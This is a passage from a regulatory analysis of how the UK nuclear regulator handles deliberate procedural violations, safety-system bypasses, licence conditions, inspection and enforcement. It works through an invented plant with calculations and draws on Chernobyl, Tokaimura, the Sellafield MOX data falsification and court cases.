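| The operator waits to see whether the alarm clears. | There have been six false alarms this month. | The wait uses up some of the nineteen spare minutes. | A light that shows whether the pump is running, and a louder alarm after five minutes |
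| One person goes to the valve instead of two. | The other wants to watch the remaining alarms. | Nobody checks the label, so a wrong choice of valve goes unnoticed. | A handle of a different shape on the reserve valve |
| The operator shuts the valve too early. | The water spoils the contents of the tank. | The liquid heats up again. | A lock that holds the valve open until the liquid has cooled |

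The last row describes a violation during recovery from a fault. ONR wants analysts to consider such violations specifically where the consequences could be serious, because they could make the fault worse. The lock is the strongest measure in the table because it works whatever the operator intends, although people can defeat locks too. It also fits ONR's general preference for engineered measures. A licensee might instead claim that the supervisor would notice the delay and send the operator to the valve. ONR expects evidence for such a claim, which would be hard to find here because the supervisor remembers the same false alarms.

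ONR expects licensees to use a suitable scheme to classify possible errors and the psychological mechanisms behind them. It does not ask for an equivalent scheme for violations, so two analysts could list quite different violations for the same task. Using James Reason's categories, or the four factors from the North Sea survey, would at least let them ask operators the same questions.

An appendix lists what inspectors may check in a nuclear power station's human reliability analysis, but the list does not include violations. The closest item is errors of commission by operators who misdiagnose a fault and take unneeded actions. The appendix does not replace the main guide, but an inspector who relied on the appendix alone could accept an analysis that left out violations.

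### Violations and the numbers

The quantitative part of the analysis contains no violation rate. Violations come up there only where inspectors check the evidence for any claimed recovery from "error and violation". A licensee can therefore take credit for correcting violations without having counted them. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that the operator forgets the valve at 0.002, then halves it because a second alarm would prompt anyone who had forgotten or was deliberately waiting. The 0.002 didn't include the chance that the operator waits, so the resulting 0.001 doesn't either, although it appears to.

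ONR's approach has some merit. A list of likely violations can lead directly to better equipment, which a doubtful probability estimate may not, and some safety cases need no human error probabilities. But if a licensee adds up the risk and compares it with ONR's numerical targets, the total may leave out violations altogether.

The limiting value, the lowest probability that can be claimed for several human actions all failing, is the best candidate for filling this gap. It is meant to allow for shared cultural factors, and a habit of waiting for alarms to clear is one. ONR's other reason for it is that unpredicted errors may dominate once the calculated probability is very small, and the same reasoning applies to unpredicted violations.

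The difficulty is the size of the limit, which the guide does not prescribe. Take the earlier example of an operator and a supervisor who can each supply the reserve water separately. Each fails 1 time in 1,000 when trying, and 1 time in 2 when a shared motive leads both to depart from the procedure. With a limit of 0.00001, the level below which inspectors look harder at a claim, the highest rate of shared departures covered is:

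*v* = (0.00001 − 0.001²) / (0.5² − 0.001²) = 0.000036

That is about 1 alarm in 28,000. Higher limits cover more:

| Limiting value | Highest rate of shared departures covered |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 alarm in 28,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 alarm in 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 1 alarm in 250 |

A limit above 0.001 would make no sense here, because the two people would then be more likely to fail together than either is to fail alone. Even a limit of 0.001 is only a fifth of the 0.005 that results if they depart from procedure together on 1 alarm in 50. The limit also doesn't affect the original claim of 1 in 1,000 for a single operator, which is already as high as the highest limit in the table.

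ONR also warns licensees not to use limiting values as a substitute for understanding the task. A licensee would be doing this if it relied on a limiting value to cover violations it had never looked for.

### Compliance that "is assured"

The condition that compliance with written procedures "is assured" comes from paragraph 633 of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. The principles are mainly guidance for inspectors, though they may be mandatory where they refer to legal requirements.

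The paragraph does not define "assured". The more workable reading is that the licensee has arrangements, such as supervision and checks, that give good reason to expect compliance. If the word meant "certain", no licensee could claim any operator action, and the violation analysis that ONR also wants would find nothing. The inspector has to judge how good the reason to expect compliance is. The rate at which people depart from the procedure would be useful evidence, but ONR does not ask for it.

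Other expectations in the human reliability guide could help an inspector test the condition. The guide expects analysts to study tasks "as they are undertaken", which may show them whether operators comply. ONR also wants analysts to consider whether relying heavily on automatic protection makes people less reliable in their own actions. For example, operators have another reason to delay acting if they believe a backup pump will start anyway.

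The guide is less helpful on why people should comply. It suggests that inspectors check whether an administrative control makes clear what somebody has to do, who does it, when, where and how, but the list leaves out the reason for the control. ONR wants controls to be "meaningful" to the people who carry them out, although it explains this mainly in terms of simple and unambiguous wording. The workers at Tokaimura had learned a simple mass limit without learning what would happen if they exceeded it.

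### Risks that are not obvious

Violation analysis also has a basis in general health and safety law. *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* require every employer, including nuclear operators, to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its employees and to other people affected by its work. ONR interprets this standard as requiring the assessment to consider human error and the risk that people will act outside their procedures and training, although the duty in regulation 3(1) mentions neither errors nor violations.

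In a footnote, ONR says that "recent judgements by the UK courts", which it does not name, established that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covers risks that are not obvious. ONR is almost certainly referring to the Court of Appeal's August 2011 judgment in *R v Tangerine Confectionery* and *R v Veolia*, two appeals decided together. The footnote closely follows Lord Justice Hughes's words in that judgment, although the guide was issued eleven years later.

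Veal's *Controlled risks* describes the two cases. An employee at Tangerine's sweet factory died after being trapped in a machine. The trial considered whether he had put himself in danger and whether the company could have foreseen that he would. In the other case, a Veolia employee was driving a van slowly behind an agency worker who was picking litter beside a dual carriageway. The driver pulled partly into the road to get round a post, and a lorry hit the van, which struck and killed the worker. Veolia blamed bad driving.

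The court dismissed both appeals. Veal, who acted for HSE according to New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011), explains that the Act concerns the cause of the risk, which may differ from the cause of the accident. The danger from the moving parts came from Tangerine's own work. Even if the employee had put himself in danger, the company still had to show that it had taken all reasonably practicable steps.

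Hughes said that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". But he found it hard to see how an employer could take practicable steps against a danger nobody could foresee. Many violations fall between the obvious and the unforeseeable. At the invented plant, anyone who counted the false alarms could foresee that operators might start to wait, even if the idea had never occurred to the licensee.

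Neither appeal established a general rule about violations, so the conclusion about people who act outside their procedures is ONR's own application of the judgment. This application is reasonable because a worker who departs from procedure can expose people to a risk that the employer's work created.

In a more recent case, *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (Court of Appeal, 2024), managers departed from company policy. Somebody had illegally drilled into a fuel pipeline in 2016, and the operator, Exolum, had sealed the hole with a temporary clamp. In March 2018, there were signs that fuel might be leaking again. Company policy for a suspected leak was to take the pressure off the pipeline and replace the petrol with a less volatile fuel. Managers consciously decided to do neither before a contractor dug down to the clamp. The petrol was at about 55 bar, enough to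 drive it out of a hole at around 250 mph.

The clamp was only dripping when the workers exposed it. Exolum said there had been no clear sign of a leak beforehand, and its lawyer argued that the risk was hypothetical. The court replied that whether a foreseeable risk exists is an objective question of fact, so it did not matter that senior managers had not expected a significant leak. It was "pure chance" that the leak was not larger. The court let the convictions stand but reduced the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million. A nuclear licensee would likewise have a poor defence if it said only that its managers had not expected operators to wait.

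### Violations in new reactor designs

ONR's published assessments of reactor designs show how it has pursued the subject with companies. In a Generic Design Assessment, ONR examines a design before a licensee seeks approval to build it at a particular site. The French companies EDF and AREVA submitted the UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor. ONR's *Step 4 Human Factors Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR* (2011) concluded that they had not presented an adequate safety case for human factors. They had analysed only four of their claims about human actions in detail.

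ONR had already asked EDF and AREVA about maintenance errors, misdiagnosis and "violation potential". The companies acknowledged that ONR thought these questions reflected "a substantial and significant gap" in the safety justification. ONR's *Identification & Substantiation of Human Based Safety Claims* then required them to supply a method that took account of violations when assessing human failures that precede or start a fault. It also required more evidence of how the design would prevent violations or limit their effects.

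The companies added material on violations to EDF's pre-construction safety report (*PCSR*) in March 2011, according to its revision history. ONR's assessment, published that December, was based on the November 2009 version and on supporting documents, many of which arrived too late for a full review. Its criticism may therefore not apply to the new material. ONR's later report on closing the issue still listed evidence about preventing and mitigating violations among what the companies had been required to provide.

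Before the work on violations was finished, ONR accepted the probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) as a basis for estimating how much human actions contributed to the overall risk. It also let the design proceed, partly because the PSA showed that human error was of limited importance. That is a fair argument about errors, but a PSA can show that violations are unimportant only if the analysts have included them. ONR's better reasons were that the UK EPR was developed from reactors with long operating experience and that later improvements for operators would seldom require changes to major structures.

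The companies could deal with only part of the problem because they had agreed with ONR to leave staffing, team organisation, training, and operating and maintenance procedures until later, when these would largely be the licensee's responsibility. A designer can provide a reliable alarm or a lock on a valve, but the licensee will determine how many people are on shift and whether the procedure is workable.

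ONR also questioned how the safety case for the AP1000, an American design, covered violations. ONR's *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017) lists three areas in which ONR had questioned the completeness of the human factors case: "violation potential", misdiagnosis and the mechanisms of human error. ONR thought that differences between British and French regulation had contributed to the problems with the UK EPR, and the companies behind the AP1000 may also have been unused to being asked about violations.

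ONR (2022) was more favourable about the UK HPR1000 reactor design, judging its human factors case adequate and leaving 15 matters for a future licensee. The executive summary discusses human error but does not mention violations, though the full assessment may cover them. The summary also reports that the design still met ONR's objectives for accident risk when analysts set every human error probability (HEP) in the PSA to 1 in 100.

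That test may give some protection against violations, even though it concerns errors. If an operator who follows the procedure fails 1 time in 1,000, and half of all departures end in failure, an HEP of 0.01 leaves room for this rate of departures:

*v* = (0.01 − 0.001) / (0.5 − 0.001) = 0.018

This is about 1 demand in 55, a useful allowance for one person acting alone but of little use when two people share a motive. If the PSA treats their failures as independent, the test gives a joint probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Shared departures at the same rate would give about 0.0045, 45 times higher. ONR criticised the companies' modelling of dependent failures but accepted their sensitivity tests as sufficient at the design stage.

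### Where production pressure fits

The human reliability guide does not mention production pressure. Its list of performance shaping factors includes workload, staffing and supervision, but not schedule, cost or output. ONR's executive summaries for the UK EPR and the UK HPR1000 do not identify production pressure as a cause of violations either. This may be partly because designers cannot know what demands a future licensee will make on its staff.

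An inspector at an operating plant still has grounds to raise management's influence, because ONR expects licensees to consider how managers and directors affect safety, and Licence Condition 17 requires management systems that give due priority to safety. At the invented plant, an analyst using the guide's list of factors could record the false alarms, the number of people on shift and the walk to the valve. To understand why operators wait, the analyst would also have to ask who is held responsible for a spoiled tank and what happened to the last person who opened the valve in response to a false alarm.

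## Controlling bypasses of safety systems

A bypass is any way of stopping a safety function from acting. For example, an operator who is tired of false alarms may be able to switch the alarm off. Not every bypass is a violation, because designers build some into the plant and managers approve others for particular jobs.

A bypass is easy to overlook because a plant runs normally without its trips, the automatic actions that shut equipment down or start protection when something goes wrong. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, illustrates this with a tightrope walker, who can carry on as usual after somebody takes away the net. Nobody may notice that a trip has been bypassed until the plant needs it.

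### Why plants need bypasses

To test a temperature sensor, a technician has to make it read high, which could set off the trip. Repairs often require disconnecting part of a safety system. Some trips would also prevent the plant from starting. For example, a trip triggered by low water flow would stop anyone from starting the pumps, because the flow begins at zero. At Chernobyl, the procedures required staff to block the turbine signal at low power.

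A bypass can also keep a plant running when a sensor fails and sends a false signal. Designers try to make safety equipment fail safe, so that a broken sensor causes a trip instead of preventing one. But ONR warns that too many of these failures are also dangerous. Staff have to restart the plant more often, they come under pressure to do so before anyone has fully dealt with the fault, and they stop believing that a trip means something is wrong. A licensee that keeps bypassing the same faulty sensor is treating the symptom, not the cause, much as the staff at Davis-Besse did when they cleaned the air coolers 28 times. ONR's assessment principles recommend preventing false trips by using majority voting among several independent channels, each of which is a complete path from a sensor to the equipment that determines whether to act.

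### Inhibits, temporary changes and defeats

Suppose the invented plant now has an automatic system as well as an operator. Four sensors measure the temperature of the tank, and the reserve valve opens if any two of them read high. Staff could stop this system from acting in several ways:

| Kind of bypass | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit | The design applies it automatically in certain plant conditions. | The system switches itself off when the tank is empty, so that staff can wash it with hot water. |
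| Approved temporary change | Staff apply it for a planned job, with permission. | A technician takes one sensor out of service to recalibrate it. |
| Override | An operator stops an automatic action by hand. | The operator shuts the valve because the high readings seem to be false. |
| Defeat | Somebody applies it without authority. | A technician connects a wire across two terminals so that the valve cannot open. |

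ONR acknowledges that plants use these words inconsistently. It calls the second kind a "veto" and uses "bypass" only for a signal route that goes around a piece of equipment. An inspector therefore has to find out what a switch does rather than rely on its label.

A signature does not make a bypass an approved change if the signer has no authority to approve it. For example, a shift supervisor who has no authority to disconnect sensors cannot authorize a wire that bypasses them. Similarly, the production engineer who reportedly accepted the use of the wide tank at Tokaimura had no authority to change the licence.

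Overrides worry ONR most, because their safety usually depends on the operator judging the situation correctly. The operators at Three Mile Island misjudged it when they cut back the emergency pumps. Under ONR's assessment principles, staff should be able to start a safety function but not cancel one that has acted correctly. The guide for inspectors is less consistent, advising that overrides should not be available as part of safety systems but then giving conditions for using them. Nobody should be able to override a system that stops a chain reaction, and an operator should be able to override cooling or containment only when the licensee has shown that nothing else would avoid more severe consequences. ONR probably wants no general override switch but accepts a narrow one for a few emergencies that the licensee has analysed in advance.

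### From request to removal

One of the four sensors has begun to read low, and recalibrating it will take four hours. The technician must first give a reason for bypassing the sensor. Under ONR's principle ESS.25, licensees should avoid taking any safety function out of service, so the request should also explain why the job cannot wait until the tank is empty. This guards against bypasses requested only to suit a schedule.

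An engineer then checks the effect on the safety case. IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* recommends confirming that the remaining safety logic still matches the design. This matters because a bypass can change the vote. If each sensor fails independently 1 time in 100, and the bypass holds a sensor's output at "normal", the results are:

| Sensors in service | Readings needed to open the valve | Chance that the system fails |
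|---|---|---|
| Four | Two of four | 1 in 250,000 |
| Three | Two of three | 1 in 3,400 |
| Two | Two of two | 1 in 50 |

Four identical sensors are never fully independent, since a bad batch or a careless technician could affect them all. ONR generally limits claims for systems without diverse equipment to 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so the licensee could not normally claim the first figure. But the last row shows why ONR rejects any bypass that leaves a system needing every remaining channel to work. ONR also wants the design to prevent staff from bypassing more than one channel at a time.

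If the remaining sensors are not enough, the plant needs a substitute measure, such as a person who reads a separate thermometer every five minutes. The licensee must be able to show sufficient control of the hazard at all times, including these four hours. The licensee should not name the control room operator as the substitute if the safety case already relies on that operator to open the valve, because it would then be counting the same person as two safeguards.

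Someone independent of the job should now approve or refuse the request. This guards against a technician rushing to finish and against an honest mistake about the vote. ONR suggests a check by a designated person "with authority to halt the proposed action". If the work requires a temporary change to an operating limit, the IAEA recommends at least as much assessment and approval as for a permanent change. Otherwise a manager could avoid a thorough review by calling the change temporary. The IAEA covers modifications to the plant itself in a separate guide.

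The technician collects a key that fits only this sensor's bypass switch, which prevents a mix-up with the next sensor. An interlock, a device that blocks an action until the right conditions exist, stops anyone from bypassing a second sensor. ONR wants this equipment designed in advance and specifically discourages temporary wires. It also wants separate bypasses for each channel, because a single switch at the valve would disable all four sensors at once.

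ONR's principle ESS.15 covers a safety system's configuration, logic and data (such as the temperature at which it trips). Staff should be able to alter these only through secure, purpose-built provisions for maintenance and testing, under strict administrative control. The principle does not name who may make changes, so the licensee has to decide. ONR is revising its principles and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

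While the bypass is on, a light in the control room should show which sensor is out of service. Without the light, an operator might trust a reading from a disconnected sensor or let another job begin on the same system. ONR expects the display to keep operators aware of the bypass for as long as it lasts, not only when it starts.

The approval should also have an end time. ONR recommends setting a maximum duration and, where practicable, building the limit into the equipment. A timer at the invented plant might sound an alarm after four hours, but it should not reconnect the sensor automatically, because the technician may still be heating it. ONR expects licensees to analyse what happens if a bypass is removed by accident. Sometimes the bypass switch also cuts the electrical supply to protect the person doing the repair, so restoring the plant's protection too early could electrocute them.

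At Chernobyl, staff had approval to disconnect the emergency cooling for a test, but they left it disconnected for nine hours after the grid controller postponed the test. If the approval had expired at the planned end of the test, somebody would have had to reconsider the bypass.

If the shift changes during the job, the outgoing crew should tell the incoming one which sensor is out, why, until when, and who is watching the thermometer. A written log guards against the outgoing crew forgetting to mention it. The new supervisor should check the switch as well as the log, since the log may not match the switch's position.

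At the end, the technician reconnects the sensor, removes the bypass and returns the key. Somebody then has to test the whole channel, because a returned key shows that the switch is in the right position, but not that the technician reconnected the cable or set the sensor correctly. The IAEA also recommends that people independent of the operating staff regularly verify compliance with the plant's limits. They might compare the log with the keys, the display and the sensors, and so discover a bypass that never went through the approval process.

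### What forty hours cost

A bypass can undermine a reliability claim even when everyone follows the approval process. Suppose a plant relies on a single trip channel, which the licensee claims will fail once in 1,000 demands, or 0.1 per cent of the time. Staff bypass it for 40 hours a year while the plant is running. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the channel is unavailable for a further:

40 / 8,760 = 0.0046, or 0.46 per cent of the time

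The chance of failure due to bypasses is more than four times the claimed figure for the equipment. Adding the two gives a total failure chance of about 0.56 per cent, or 1 in 180. ONR divides safety systems into classes and expects a Class 1 system, the most reliable kind, to fail no more than 1 time in 1,000. The bypasses would put this channel in the Class 2 range, although the equipment is as reliable as the licensee claimed.

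To limit the effect of bypasses to a tenth of the original claim, staff could disconnect the channel for only 53 minutes a year. A licensee that needs longer can add another channel or do the work when a trip cannot be required. For example, testing the hypothetical plant's sensors while the tank is empty does not increase the risk of boiling.

The calculation assumes that a fault is no more likely during the bypass than at any other time. But suppose staff also work on the main cooling pump during the same 40 hours, making it ten times more likely to stop. The share of pump failures that occur during the bypass is then:

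(10 × 40) / (10 × 40 + 8,720) = 0.044

The trip would now fail on about 1 demand in 22. Two maintenance teams could cause this without either breaking a rule if nobody compared their schedules.

Forgotten bypasses can matter more than planned ones. Suppose the 40 hours consist of ten four-hour jobs, and after 1 job in 50 somebody leaves the bypass on for a month, or 730 hours:

10 × 1/50 × 730 = 146 hours a year, on average

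This is more than three times the planned total. A display and a test after each job may therefore improve reliability more than faster maintenance would.

An average also doesn't show the risk at any one moment. During the 40 hours, a plant with only one trip channel has no automatic protection. ONR's principles therefore require the safety case to specify which combinations of equipment may be out of service in each operating state. The IAEA recommends assessing the cumulative effect of outages and setting shorter limits than the probabilistic analysis alone would allow.

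None of these figures includes defeats, because the log does not record them. Even a 1 in 100 chance that somebody has wired around the channel would add ten times the claimed failure rate. As with other violations, the analyst would need evidence from the plant, such as the results of unannounced inspections of the terminals.

### What the US regulator concluded after Chernobyl

Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, said that nuclear plants needed staff who do not go "bypassing safety systems in the dark of the night to run a test", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘No Clear-Cut’ Link*. In the agency's full assessment, *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (1989), NRC staff concluded that the accident did not call for immediate changes to the rules on the design or operation of American reactors. They recommended further work on certain issues, most of which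 the agency was already considering.

NRC's *Task CH1* describes a plan to revise Regulatory Guide 1.47, the agency's guidance on indicating bypassed safety systems. The revision was meant to improve the display of individual bypasses and the administrative controls over them, and to address an item on monitoring the status of safety systems in the NRC's action plan after Three Mile Island. The staff classed the work as a "licensing issue" rather than a safety issue because they saw it as a way to increase their knowledge. In 2011 the NRC decided to stop pursuing licensing issues in its programme for generic safety issues. That decision was administrative and is not evidence either way about whether plants had improved their control of bypasses.

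The staff justified the work by calling bypassing "a key part of the cause" of the Chernobyl accident, a view that INSAG's 1992 report did not support. The plan also concentrated on people who inadvertently disable a safety function by bypassing too many parts of a system during a test. The Chernobyl staff knew that they had disconnected the emergency cooling, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning light. A display is still worth having because people forget, but it does little to restrain someone who has decided to run the plant without protection.

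Two other items in the same programme dealt more directly with deliberate departures. The first was procedure violations at American plants. NRC staff believed that these were infrequent and that people rarely committed them knowingly, but admitted that the nature and extent of the violations were "basically unknown". The second was the reviews that licensees must carry out before any test or change that their safety analysis does not describe. Licensees had completed thousands of these reviews successfully, but some had been inadequate. As a result, the NRC had not always had the chance to examine a test that raised a new safety question, and an unacceptable change to a safety feature could go undetected for a long time.

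### An approver who can refuse

Requiring approval for a bypass protects a plant only if the approver can refuse. If the approver is also responsible for the week's output, and refusing means emptying the tank and losing two days' production, the required signature adds little protection because the approver has the same motive as the person asking.

Formal independence may not be enough. The Morton Thiokol managers who withdrew their advice against launching Challenger worked for a different organisation from NASA, but NASA was their customer. An approver needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad request and a manager who will not punish a refusal. Enough time also helps, because someone who has to decide in ten minutes, with a crew standing idle, will find it hard to check the vote or ask whether the job could wait.

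The record of past decisions is only moderately useful. If an approver has accepted all of the last 200 requests, the requests may have been good, or the approver may be unable to refuse. An auditor could look for requests that staff withdrew or changed after questions, which would suggest that the review was genuine. A stronger test would be to wait for a busy week and submit a request that ought to fail, such as a bypass that leaves two sensors that must both agree before the safety system acts.

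The licensee can also make refusal easier by deciding the consequences beforehand. The IAEA recommends that a plant's limits specify what staff must do, and by when, if too little safety equipment is working. At the invented plant, the rule might be to empty the tank if the sensor is still out of service after four hours. The approver would then not have to order an expensive shutdown on personal judgement. Anyone who wanted more time would have to request a change to the limit, which requires a full assessment.

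Physical controls help for a similar reason. An interlock that prevents a second bypass works even when the approver gives in. But a technician may be able to get around the interlock with a wire, and a manager who can overrule an approver can probably find someone to do it.

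## Licence conditions, inspection and deliberate non-compliance

A technician who wires around an interlock can put the licensee in breach of its site licence. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to nuclear site licences, and breaking one is a criminal offence. ONR's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2020) describes the conditions as the main basis for regulating nuclear safety. Most of them set goals and leave the licensee to decide how to meet them. Seven bear directly on deliberate departures:

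| Condition | What the licensee must do | A knowing breach at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 7, incidents | Notify, record, investigate and report incidents on the site | A supervisor keeps quiet after the reserve water arrives with a minute to spare. |
| 17, management systems | Run management systems that give due priority to safety | Managers keep a bonus that they know rewards operators for waiting. |
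| 23, operating rules | Keep the plant within the limits from the safety case | Staff fill the tank although the reserve supply is below its minimum. |
| 24, written instructions | Make sure that people follow written instructions in work that may affect safety | The operator waits instead of going to the valve. |
| 25, records | Keep adequate records of operation, inspection and maintenance | The operator writes down a false departure time. |
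| 26, supervision | Put suitably qualified and experienced people in control of such work | A manager gives the job to someone who has not had the training. |
| 27, safety mechanisms | Keep safety devices connected and in good working order | A technician wires the reserve valve shut. |

Conditions 23 and 24 require compliance itself, while Condition 7 requires adequate arrangements for reporting incidents. One hidden incident does not show that those arrangements were inadequate, because the supervisor who hid it may have ignored a good reporting system.

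### What an inspector can find

ONR's *General inspection guide*, last updated in August 2026, says that ONR announces most inspections so that the right staff and records are available. When inspectors examine a particular safety system, they fix the date eight weeks ahead and send the licensee the plan two weeks ahead. Announced inspections are better at revealing errors than violations, because a crew that misunderstands a procedure will probably still do so in front of an inspector, while one that knowingly waits instead of following it can comply for the day. Inspectors may also arrive unannounced, including at night, although they rarely do so in response to an event and need a senior colleague's agreement.

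The guide has no separate advice on deliberate breaches, but several of its methods could reveal them. One is to watch people work. Inspectors should consider spending half a day walking round the plant, where they might observe the control room or a shift handover. This can expose habits so routine that nobody thinks to hide them, but it is a poor way to catch an occasional departure. Suppose inspectors spend 40 hours a year in the invented plant's control room, where there are 72 alarms a year and operators wait on 1 alarm in 50:

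72 × 40 / 8,760 = 0.33 alarms a year

Inspectors would see an alarm about once every three years and a deliberate wait about once every 150 years, even if their presence did not change anyone's behaviour.

Records cover the hours when no inspector is there. If the log has the operator leaving at 02:10 and the valve room door opened at 02:25, somebody has to explain the difference. Comparing records this way requires a second source that staff cannot edit, and it misses whatever neither source records. It may also leave the motive unclear. ONR's *Springfields Works inspection ID 54195* (2026) reports that in February 2026 inspectors rated six of nine subjects at the Springfields fuel site Amber, the middle of three ratings. One of the six was the site's operating and accounting records for nuclear material. An Amber rating means a significant shortfall. It does not distinguish careless records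 from false ones, and nothing in the published findings suggests that anyone at Springfields falsified records. Published ratings are therefore of little use for counting knowing breaches.

Incident reports have a similar weakness. A year earlier, inspectors checked how Springfields had followed up its incidents, and ONR's *Springfields Works inspection ID 53574* (2025) gave conditions 7 and 17 a Green rating. The inspectors sampled investigations of incidents that the company had reported, so the sample could not have included any incident that staff kept to themselves.

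Interviews can uncover such incidents if the inspector asks good questions. An operator who is asked "Do you follow the procedure?" is likely to answer yes. An inspector will learn more by asking what the operator expects to have to do at the next alarm, as Hudson and colleagues recommend. But an operator who learned the local practice from co-workers may not know that it breaks a rule, and one who does know may lie.

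Temporary instructions are worth reading because they show where managers have already changed the written method. An inspector who compared JCO's 1996 manual with its licence would have seen that the manual told workers at Tokaimura to use buckets, which the licence did not permit, but would have found nothing in writing about the wide tank.

Trade unions appoint safety representatives, who have a legal right to inspect the workplace and investigate complaints. ONR prefers inspectors to meet them without managers present, so that the representatives can speak without fear of reprisal. They are well placed to report pressure from managers, but may be less likely to report a shortcut that their members like because it saves effort. A whistleblower may report either, but only if willing to take the risk, so ONR cannot infer from silence that there are no problems.

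### The copied measurements at Sellafield

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, made mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium at a pilot plant at Sellafield in north-west England. A machine measured the diameter of every fuel pellet and rejected those outside the limits. Workers then measured a small sample again by hand and entered the readings in a spreadsheet. Some of them skipped the measuring and instead copied an old spreadsheet and changed the lot and batch numbers, as *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* describes.

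In its first statement, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, BNFL said its own procedural checks had uncovered the false data. Copying is easy to detect once someone compares the sheets. If each sheet had 20 readings, and each reading were equally likely to take any of five values, two genuine sheets would match completely about once in 95 trillion comparisons. A worker who invented new numbers would have been much harder to catch.

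BNFL told the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the part of HSE that then regulated nuclear sites, on 10 September 1999. The company was already investigating whether the problem affected fuel sent to Japan, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), the UK Parliament's record. BNFL stopped production two days after telling the inspectorate (European Parliament, 2000). The press nevertheless reported at first that the shipment to Japan was unaffected. By May 2000 a minister had confirmed in another answer (Hansard, 2000) that four of the affected fuel assemblies were in Japan.

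The inspectorate's report of 18 February 2000, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, blamed "a systematic management failure". The inspectorate could not establish a motive, but it found that the tedious job, a badly designed workstation and an easily manipulated computer system had contributed. The workers may also have thought the second check pointless, since a machine had already measured every pellet. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet that summarised the report, put the start of the falsification in 1996 and implicated four of the five shifts. If that is correct, the falsification was a routine violation in Reason's sense.

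The inspectorate concluded from the automated check that the fuel was safe. *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry* raises the possibility of uncontrolled nuclear reactions, but the inspectorate's conclusion is better supported. Still, a second measurement is meant partly to catch faults in the first. If the machine had begun misreading diameters, the copied spreadsheets would have continued to show good pellets.

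The consequences far outweighed the effort saved. BNFL dismissed five workers, and its chief executive resigned. Japan banned further imports of the company's MOX fuel and wanted BNFL to take back the fuel already delivered. In Germany, the Unterweser power station had to shut down because it contained BNFL fuel with false data, although the fuel had been in the reactor for almost three years without trouble. The British government had hoped to raise £1.5 billion by selling 49 per cent of BNFL before the next election, but had to postpone the sale.

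HSE kept the plant shut until BNFL had removed its managers, replaced or retrained the operators and corrected the checking process. Nuclear Engineering International's *BNFL meets safety targets* reports that HSE later accepted that the company had carried out all of HSE's recommendations, after examining records, inspecting the plant and interviewing staff.

### Where intent enters ONR's response

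Inspectors use ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* to help decide how to respond to a breach, but it does not dictate the result. Suppose an inspector finds that operators at the invented plant regularly wait ten minutes after an alarm.

1. The inspector judges the risk. Boiling could seriously harm people, and the safeguard is weakened but not absent, so the risk is "substantial". If the safeguard were absent, it would be "extreme".
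2. The inspector asks how firmly the law defines what the licensee should have done. A "defined" standard leaves no choice of method, while an "established" one sets a clear goal. ONR gives the licence conditions as an example of established standards, although some contain defined requirements.
3. The two answers give a baseline. For a substantial risk and an established standard, it is an enforcement letter. With a defined standard, it would be a formal notice, a direction or the use of powers under the licence.
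4. The inspector considers the licensee's record and attitude, which can raise the response above the baseline but not lower it.
5. Wider considerations, such as the public interest, can then raise or lower it.

Intent plays no part in the first three steps. The baseline would be the same if the operators had misread the procedure. At the fourth step, the inspector asks whether the licensee has a history of similar incidents or enforcement, whether it intends to comply, and whether it is deliberately avoiding legal requirements for commercial gain. None of these factors automatically leads to a stronger response. These factors concern the organisation, so an operator's secret habit may matter less than a manager's decision to tolerate it.

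ONR treats failure to report an incident differently, because reporting does not itself control a risk. Under condition 7, the model classes failures to report individual events as minor, even if the events could have affected safety, and the baseline response is only advice. It does not mention concealment. Under the nuclear security regulations, wilful intent to withhold or delay a report falls into the most serious category, for which the baseline is a notice or direction. An inspector can still escalate the response to a concealed safety incident, but there is a good case for making the two baselines alike.

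The enforcement policy gives intent more weight in decisions about prosecution. ONR normally expects to prosecute, or in Scotland to recommend prosecution, for reckless disregard of safety requirements, for repeated breaches that create significant risk, and for wilfully false information about a matter that creates significant risk. It will also consider prosecution if a risky breach continued despite warnings from employees, so managers who ignore a whistleblower may make their own position worse. In a case like Sellafield's, where the data were false but the fuel was safe, the condition about significant risk might not be met, and a prosecutor would probably need another ground, such as the company's general record.

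Individuals can also face prosecution. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employees must take reasonable care, and nobody may intentionally or recklessly interfere with safety equipment. Directors and managers are liable if the company's offence happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. ONR's *Enforcement* (2024), an earlier version of the model, told inspectors to consider the employer's actions when deciding whether to prosecute an employee. It also allowed inspectors to give a verbal warning, which they recorded and asked the employee to sign.

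### The American rule on deliberate misconduct

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.5 prohibits employees of a nuclear licensee or its contractors from engaging in deliberate misconduct that puts the licensee in violation of its licence or the NRC's rules, or that would have done so if nobody had detected it. It also prohibits them from deliberately submitting information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. Misconduct is deliberate if the person intentionally does or omits something, knowing that this would cause a violation or that it breaks a requirement such as a company procedure. The NRC can bar the person from licensed work.

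The American rule requires knowledge, so it is narrower than the British duty of reasonable care, which an employee can breach through carelessness alone. At Tokaimura, the American rule would have covered the managers who hid the manual from the regulator, but not workers who followed it in good faith.

### Whether punishment helps

The argument for punishing deliberate breaches is that punishment can deter people from choosing to break a rule, but not from turning the wrong valve by mistake. However, deterrence also depends on detection, and the inspectors in the control room example would see only about 1 in 220 deliberate waits.

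Punishment may also stop people from reporting. Suppose staff depart from procedure 100 times a year and report 30 of the departures. Managers then announce that they will dismiss anyone who breaks a rule. Departures fall to 80, but reports fall to four:

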